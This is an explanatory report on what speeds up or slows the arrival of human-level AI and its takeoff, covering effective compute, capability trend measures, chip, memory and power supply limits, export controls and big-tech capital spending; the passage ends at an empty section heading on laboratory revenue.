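# Speed bumps and accelerators on the way to human-level AI, and their effect on takeoff

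## What counts as a speed bump or an accelerator

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. How soon it arrives depends on chips, electricity, money, data, ideas and politics. A speed bump is a factor that would make it arrive later than people would otherwise expect, and an accelerator is one that would make it arrive sooner. The same factors also affect how fast AI improves after reaching human level, sometimes in the opposite direction, so a factor that delays human-level AI may speed up the progress that follows.

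### The list of 2012

The two terms go back to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), who in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* gave up on predicting the date directly. Experts had a poor record with such forecasts, and extrapolating the growth of hardware only helps if hardware is the missing piece. So they listed things that could slow progress or speed it up. There were four speed bumps:

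- An end to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Without it, computing would stop getting cheaper at the accustomed rate.
- Depletion of low-hanging fruit. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later advances may take more work.
- Societal collapse. A political, economic or natural disaster could bring research to a near standstill.
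- Disinclination. People might not want to build such machines, or might stop others from building them.

And seven accelerators:

- More hardware, which makes brute-force methods workable and lets researchers run more experiments.
- Better algorithms, since a mathematical insight can cut the computation for a task by orders of magnitude with no new chips.
- Massive datasets, which had already done a great deal for speech recognition and machine translation.
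- Progress in psychology and neuroscience, because engineers can copy what scientists learn about how brains work.
- Accelerated science, meaning more scientists in more countries, with better tools.
- Economic incentive. The closer machines come to human performance, the more employers will pay for them.
- First-mover incentives. A state or company that expects a large advantage from being first will spend heavily to get there.

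Several of these speed bumps and accelerators are opposite changes in the same factor. An end to Moore's law and more hardware both affect how much computing a given sum buys. Depletion of low-hanging fruit and better algorithms both concern how many useful ideas researchers find per year of work. The balance between disinclination and the two incentives determines how much effort goes into AI development. Data appears only as an accelerator, though a shortage of it would be a speed bump. Societal collapse has no corresponding accelerator.

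The list doesn't include magnitudes, so readers can't tell whether the end of Moore's law would delay human-level AI by two years or thirty, or whether better algorithms could make up for it. Answering those questions requires estimating how much each factor contributes to AI progress.

### Effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems, and they count it in operations or in chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, so it doubles when half the compute suffices. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

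effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory triples its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Because the two factors multiply, their doublings add, which makes the effect of a speed bump easy to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute doubles 1.5 times a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year, and human-level AI needs about a thousand times today's effective compute, or about ten doublings. At 2.5 doublings a year, reaching it would take four years. If training compute stopped growing tomorrow and efficiency kept doubling once a year, it would take ten years.

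A chip shortage might well slow gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as growth in compute, because researchers find better algorithms by trying them out. This takes experimental compute (compute for tests rather than for the final training run of a released model). The link between the two is one reason to be wary of estimates that change one input and hold the rest fixed.

Data is another ingredient. A larger training run needs enough material to learn from, and better material can give the same capability with less compute, a gain that an outside observer may well count as algorithmic efficiency. All of these ingredients depend on money and research effort. Money pays for chips, electricity, data and salaries, and research effort turns them into better methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly divides the process into inputs (data, human labour, compute and, increasingly,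 AI coding agents), the research that converts them, and the resulting capabilities. The accounting is circular because the coding agents used in this year's research are an output of last year's.

The formula covers only training, but a finished model can often do better with more compute when it is used. The formula also doesn't specify how much capability a doubling of effective compute brings, which is an empirical question, or how much capability would count as human-level.

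### Arrival and takeoff

The choice of milestone has a large effect on forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It contrasts two median dates from a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines. Even under a single definition, changing how the question is framed can move answers by ten to fifteen years. A five-year delay from a speed bump is smaller than that, so comparing forecasts from before and after an event is of little use unless the definition and wording stay the same.

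In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes timelines as how long people expect various milestones to take, and complains that different people have different milestones in mind.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and it can be fast or slow whenever human-level AI arrives. Human-level AI could arrive in 2030 and improve gradually for twenty years, or arrive in 2050 and far surpass humans within a year. A lasting shortage of chips would probably delay the arrival and slow the takeoff too. A missing idea also delays the arrival, but hardware piles up unused in the meantime, and this stock (an overhang) can then speed up the takeoff.

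A very fast takeoff driven by AI itself is called an intelligence explosion, a term with two competing meanings. In the looser one, AI-driven acceleration squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes in nearly these words what some economic models predict once AI agents automate AI research.

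Some economists reserve the term for growth without bound in finite time. Suppose the level of technology, A, grows according to dA/dt = cA², where c is a positive constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next three take six, three and one and a half months, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty-four months. Exponential growth, dA/dt = cA, never becomes infinite in finite time, however large c is, because every doubling takes the same time.

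Growth can be an explosion in either sense without being one in the other. If A multiplies a thousandfold in a year and then hits a ceiling, that is an explosion only in the looser sense. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1 per cent less time than the last, A becomes infinite after a century, which meets the stricter definition, but growth would not look explosive for most of that time. No physical process actually reaches infinity, so the stricter sense applies only to equations, and only an explosion in the looser sense could happen.

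### The present pace

Calling something a speed bump or an accelerator requires a baseline rate of progress, which mostly comes from two measures. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score per model. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index and finds a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

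Anthropic set the latest record on 9 November 2026 with the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Five points is a bit over four months of progress at the earlier rate. Bogaart and colleagues place the new score above that trend but call it just one data point, which seems right, since records come in jumps and a line through any single jump looks steep. The jump is at least larger than the effect of Epoch's recent switch to a Bayesian scoring method, which moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average.

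Data from inside Anthropic suggest a larger speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's in-house version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that the overall pace has doubled, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 and lists METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

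It is unclear how much of this applies to the whole field. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a one-off jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. For the frontier in general, 14 to 16 points a year is the better-supported baseline. The doubling is an estimate for one company, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for it.

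The second measure is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

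p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off with length. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

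Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on the period and on the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the doubling times again:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

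Each column shows that growth has sped up. In the last two rows, changing the tasks shortens the doubling time by about 20 per cent, although the models are largely the same. The first row uses original-suite estimates for the oldest models in both columns. The ECI offers a rough cross-check. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, which at 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. This is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

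By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the suite. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Performance lags behind on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

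The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the check could not test for.

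Equal doublings of the time horizon may also not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in how hard they are for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, so models crossed this easier range during the same years that growth seemed to speed up. That probably explains part of the speed-up but not all of it, because the horizon kept doubling about every four months on harder tasks, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies the same objection to every available measure. No unit of AI capability represents the same amount everywhere on its scale,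 the way a degree Celsius does for heating, so progress that is twice as fast on an index may not be twice as fast in any deeper sense.

AI's time horizons also appear to be much shorter on ordinary work than on test tasks. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, and finds 80 per cent success at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to the task, and people who know the project would finish sooner. Naam estimates that this accounts for a factor of ten at most. He also finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark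 trend implies. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, the baseline for useful research work is lower than either index suggests.

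## Chips, memory and electricity

Training compute, one of the two factors in effective compute, depends on chips, memory, data centres and electricity. Each has its own supply limit and lead time, and the tightest limit determines how much compute developers get in a given year. Outsiders can measure compute better than the other inputs because chip sales appear in company accounts and satellites can photograph data centres.

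### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. His claim was about how many components a manufacturer could economically fit on a chip, not its speed. For decades chips also got faster, because smaller transistors switched faster and used less power. That stopped in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer raise clock rates without overheating the chip. Transistors have kept shrinking, but more slowly, and each new generation of factories costs more than the last.

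A doubling every two years is growth of about 1.4 times a year. The largest AI computers have grown much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. Their performance grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year.

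The number of chips grew because companies spent more. Summit, the leading system in early 2019, was a US government machine for science with 27,648 AI chips and a power demand of 13 megawatts (MW). By March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, a power demand of about 300 MW and about $7 billion of hardware. Across the leading systems, hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. The performance of the fastest traditional supercomputers, which mostly depend on government budgets, grew by a factor of only 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023.

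AI chips themselves improved at about the pace of Moore's law, with their speed on 16-bit arithmetic growing by a factor of 1.38 a year. The leading systems improved faster because their owners bought the newest chips. Specialisation also helped, because training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Designers fill AI chips with circuits for that job and leave out much of what a general-purpose processor needs.

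Lower precision brought a further gain, which the factor of 2.5 leaves out. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. Training moved from 32 bits to 16, and partly to 8, during the years that Pilz and colleagues studied. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 3.0 times a year when measured at the best precision each system offers, against 2.7 times at a constant 16 bits. This gain can't continue for long, since only three halvings remain between 8 bits and 1.

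These figures give a rough size for the first speed bump on the 2012 list. If chips stopped improving and their number kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the computing power of the largest systems would double about every 18 months instead of every nine. Companies could compensate by buying chips faster, but they would need more electricity than they now expect, because almost all the gains in energy efficiency (a factor of 1.34 a year) have come from newer chips. The 18-month estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that every kind of improvement stops at once, and designers could still gain something from better layouts after transistors stopped shrinking.

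### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading US designers of AI chips. Their designs determine how good the chips are but don't limit how many can be made, since one design can be used for any number of chips. Output depends on processor fabrication, memory supply and the packaging that joins the two, and a handful of firms control each of these.

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. This step is called lithography, and the finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced wafers. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so a war there would cut off most of the supply of these wafers. New factories take years to build. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew 8 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, while its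 investment grew 15 per cent a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that raising investment by 50 per cent a year would increase capacity growth to only about 27 per cent a year.

In 2025 the four designers took only about 12 per cent of advanced wafer production, and the rest went into phones, personal computers and other products. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new factory. The supply of wafers would be a severe limit if AI already used most of them.

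Memory offers less room for expansion. A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, almost entirely for AI. Much of their increase in output in 2024 came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, and they can convert each line only once.

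Packaging then joins the processor to the memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with denser wiring than conventional packaging can provide. A new packaging plant needs complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives quarterly estimates showing that the main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed at least once since 2024. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, and the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, but by then memory had run short. The designers used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and all three HBM manufacturers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI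 reports that the memory shortage will probably continue through 2027.

Newer chips make the shortage worse because they carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the H200, so the same supply of memory is enough for about half as many chips. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. These offers suggest that a higher price alone won't get them much more memory soon.

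There may not be much spare packaging capacity either, since the four designers still take more than 80 per cent of it. Advanced wafers are likely to be the next shortage. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and as AI's share of such wafers grows, there will be fewer other customers to outbid. Ending one shortage therefore adds less compute than it might seem to. For example, packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, but the number of AI chips couldn't rise faster than the supply of memory for them.

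### How fast the supply grows

The best-known estimate of growth in the world's AI computing capacity comes from Epoch AI, which estimated from chip sales that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's newer estimate, from 29 October 2026, is lower. It found that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

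The seven-month doubling time is for the total stock of chips and includes the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the nine-month doubling time is for new chips and starts after the rush. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow that fast too, and its growth already seems to be slowing toward that rate. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6-fold over a year. Nine months is the better number for a forecast that starts today. Over four years, it implies about 40-fold growth instead of 120-fold.

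Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July. By contrast, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million H100s. All the AI chips in the world equalled a little over 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by the technology site The Decoder.

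The leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a while, as they take a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and OpenAI's own computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers starting with a 25 per cent share would be using all of the world's AI compute in about three years if the total grew 2.5-fold a year, and could then grow no faster than the industry.

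Training also competes with everyday use of the models. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). In May 2026 it found that demand for inference appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Better hardware partly offsets this. In one year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so counting arithmetic operations understates how much new chips add for running agents. If demand still exceeds supply, companies will have to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

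### Data centres and the grid

A chip takes about four months to produce, but the data centre and its power supply can take much longer. Most of the times below come from Epoch AI's 2024 study. The data-centre range comes from large sites that Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits, and the chip figure comes from its estimates of component supply.

| What companies have to build or obtain | Usual time |
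|---|---|
| AI chip, from fabrication of the processor to shipment | about 16 weeks |
| Gas or solar power plant | under 2 years |
| Electrical transformer | up to 2 years |
| Data centre, from start of construction to 1 gigawatt (GW) | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Power station above 3 GW | about 5 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the US grid | about 5 years |
| Transmission line | about 10 years |

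The shortest time in the data-centre range was a builder's plan, and such plans tend to slip. xAI meant to bring its second site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, to a gigawatt within 12 months, by February 2026. Epoch AI's timeline shows the site with the computing power of about 560,000 H100s in April, half of what it projected for July. The site had probably not reached a gigawatt by April, so the delay was at least two months. Even with the delay, the build took well under two years.

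In November 2026 the largest AI data center was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its power at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch's figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling, and about one in five of its estimates is likely to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

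Epoch AI calculates that, since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Projects now under way imply a slower pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about 16 months.

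This may not amount to a slowdown. If power doubles every year, as it did in the data of Pilz and colleagues, then starting from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025, the largest site in spring 2028 would need about 2.7 GW, the same as Fairwater with its cooling. The ten-month pace may have been a burst above the longer trend. A site that doesn't exist yet could also overtake Fairwater, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

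The cost of electricity is a smaller obstacle than the time it takes to secure a supply. An H100 costs about $30,000, and Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building enough gas plant capacity to run it and paying for the fuel during training would add around $6,000, or 20 per cent. By 2030 this would rise to about 40 per cent, because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much power. A company that spends billions on chips can afford this. But it can't pay to skip a five-year queue for a grid connection, or build a transmission line in two years.

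Companies therefore try to bypass the grid by building data centres next to a power station or building their own plant, which can cause conflict with other grid users. Amazon sought up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit it to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of the cost of the grid. Residents and local authorities may also oppose a data centre because of its effect on power bills, water or land. A refusal in one town matters less for the national supply than a shortage of transformers, because the developer can go elsewhere. Refusals become a speed bump if they are so common that developers run out of sites with power.

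Long construction times also affect the takeoff. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within a year, nearly all the chips and power supplies available that year would be ones that companies had already built or started building. Even a very capable AI system with unlimited money would have to wait for most new factories and power lines. A slower takeoff, over five or ten years, could use factories and power lines built after it began.

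### The forecast for 2030

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, faster than the 3.0-fold annual growth in the computing power of company-owned systems. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to longer training, since the duration of the largest runs has increased 1.4-fold a year. Runs will eventually stop getting longer. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer who trains for that long misses the better methods that appear in the meantime.

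The study put the trend at fourfold growth a year and extended it to 2030, which gave a training run of 2 × 10^29 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. It then estimated how large a run each possible limit would permit.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
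| Power across many US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each drew 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. The study assumed that chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Meta's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW. No industrial plant uses that much, and large aluminium smelters need about a gigawatt.

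A developer can avoid the limit at a single site by spreading the run over several. The chips process the training data in batches, and the sites only have to exchange results after each batch. That exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds over a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres, which allows up to 240 million batches in 300 days, more than enough for a run of this size. The amount of data is a larger problem, but more fibre and switches would solve it at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

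The limit in the last row of the table comes from work that can't run in parallel. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers one after another, and the next batch must wait for the result. Larger batches help up to a point, after which they waste computation. This limit is well above the others, so it shouldn't matter before 2030.

The run would need almost 20 million H100s or equivalent chips. One company might get a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be around 100 million. The study's median projection was comfortably above this, though its range was wide. It concluded that the run was likely feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached and chips the second.

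Two years later, the supply of chips has grown at least as fast as the study expected. It projected that production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, in line with packaging capacity. By the midpoints of Epoch's later estimates, that capacity rose about 160 per cent in 2024 and nearly 90 per cent in 2025. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling every nine months from its January 2026 level, it will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s in early 2028. The memory shortage could delay this, but there are two years to spare.

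Power is also close to the forecast. The study projected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and New Carlisle passed 1 GW in 2026. It also projected that all US AI data centres together would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030, which implies around 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. AI chips worldwide needed over 10 GW by the end of 2025. The US share is somewhere between half and three-quarters, so the country was probably about on schedule. Pilz and colleagues also regard power as the main constraint, and their trend points to 9 GW for a single system in June 2030.

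So far, packaging and memory have held back AI chips more visibly than electricity has. That order differs from the study's but doesn't refute it, because the study had already named packaging and memory as the immediate constraints on chip production. Its claim about power concerns a run of several gigawatts, which nobody has tried yet.

Training runs are harder to check. The largest known run is that of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. This is 400 times short of the forecast, and compute would have to grow fourfold each year to close the gap by the end of 2029. Developers have probably trained larger models since without publishing the figures. Colossus 2, which has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, eight times the compute of Grok 4, if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical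 speed, a common assumption. With 8-bit arithmetic and a run of 300 days, it could perform six times as much, which would still be nine times short of the forecast. If the computing power of the largest sites doubled every ten months, such a run would reach the forecast in early 2029. If it doubled every 16 months, that would happen in late 2030.

So the physical supply seems able to support something close to the present trend until about 2030, if someone pays for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches the same conclusion and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might be wrong. There is much less evidence about what happens after 2030. A training run with ten times the compute of a 6 GW run would need 60 GW at the same efficiency, while the whole US generated an average of 477 GW in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and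 colleagues, 2026) also warns that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit compute, and notes that better algorithms have so far depended on growth in compute.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict supply on purpose. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and China has never been able to buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Controls added at the end of 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory. China had been a major buyer until then, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that December. The new rules effectively ended these sales, though stocks from before the deadline would have softened the effect at first.

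China has much less AI compute than the United States. In Pilz and colleagues' data, its share of the world's AI supercomputer performance fell from about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 to about 15 per cent in March 2025, while the US share rose to around 75 per cent. Export controls probably don't explain the whole change. US companies greatly increased their spending in those years, which would have lowered China's share even without controls. Pilz and colleagues also doubt the 40 per cent figure, because their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

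Individual sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Alibaba's larger site at Zhangbei had the computing power of about 130,000 H100s in January, or 12 per cent of Colossus 2. One would expect smuggling to narrow the gap, and there are signs of it.

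China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is less than half the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus in March 2025, so smuggling on this route helps Chinese developers but does not come close to replacing legal imports.

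The gap in capabilities is smaller than the gap in compute. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That is only one field, and catching up is easier than leading because followers can learn from published methods and from the leaders' models. Still, it suggests that a country with a small fraction of the leader's compute can stay within a year of the leader, at least for now.

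The controls have less effect on when human-level AI first arrives anywhere. The four US chip designers soon needed the memory that China could no longer buy. While a component is scarce, restricting one country's supply can therefore slightly increase another's, and the world total falls only if factories make less.

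## Investment and revenue

Customers currently pay for part of the chips, data centres and power stations, and investors who expect many more customers pay for the rest. If those investors stopped expecting that growth, compute would start growing more slowly long before it reached the physical limits.

### What the money buys

AI laboratories make progress by spending money on compute, data and researchers. They spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development, and that less than half of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models.

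Salaries are the other large cost. For GPT-4 and a few other large models of its time, Epoch AI estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs. Most of the rest was computing hardware, and electricity was 2 to 6 per cent. Compute has probably taken a larger share since then, but company accounts don't show the split for development alone. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) puts Anthropic's compute costs for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.6 billion, about 53 per cent of its operating expenses. That figure includes running Claude for customers, and the other 47 per cent includes marketing and administration as well as research salaries.

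Epoch AI estimates that the staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI reports that the electrical capacity of its computers grew about threefold a year over the same period. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the company's compute per employee probably rose even as it hired quickly. Hiring can add only so much, though, because experienced researchers are scarce, and when a laboratory hires one from a rival, the rival's loss offsets part of the gain.

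### Capital spending

Most of the chips belong to large technology companies, which use them or rent them out. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans changed.

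| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July one because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so money wasn't the constraint in that case. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. Another count gives $497 billion, perhaps because it treats leased equipment differently. Both counts are more trustworthy than the plans because they record past spending.

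The companies' investment has now caught up with the cash their businesses generate. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the source of the lower count, reports that the four companies took in $402 billion from operations and invested $257 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026, they took in $498 billion, up 24 per cent, and invested $497 billion, up 93 per cent. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion on buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, but bought back none in the same period of 2026.

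Any further increase therefore has to come mostly from savings, loans or new shareholders. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Investors seem willing to pay for more data centres but have started to ask when the profits will come.

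### Revenue of the laboratories

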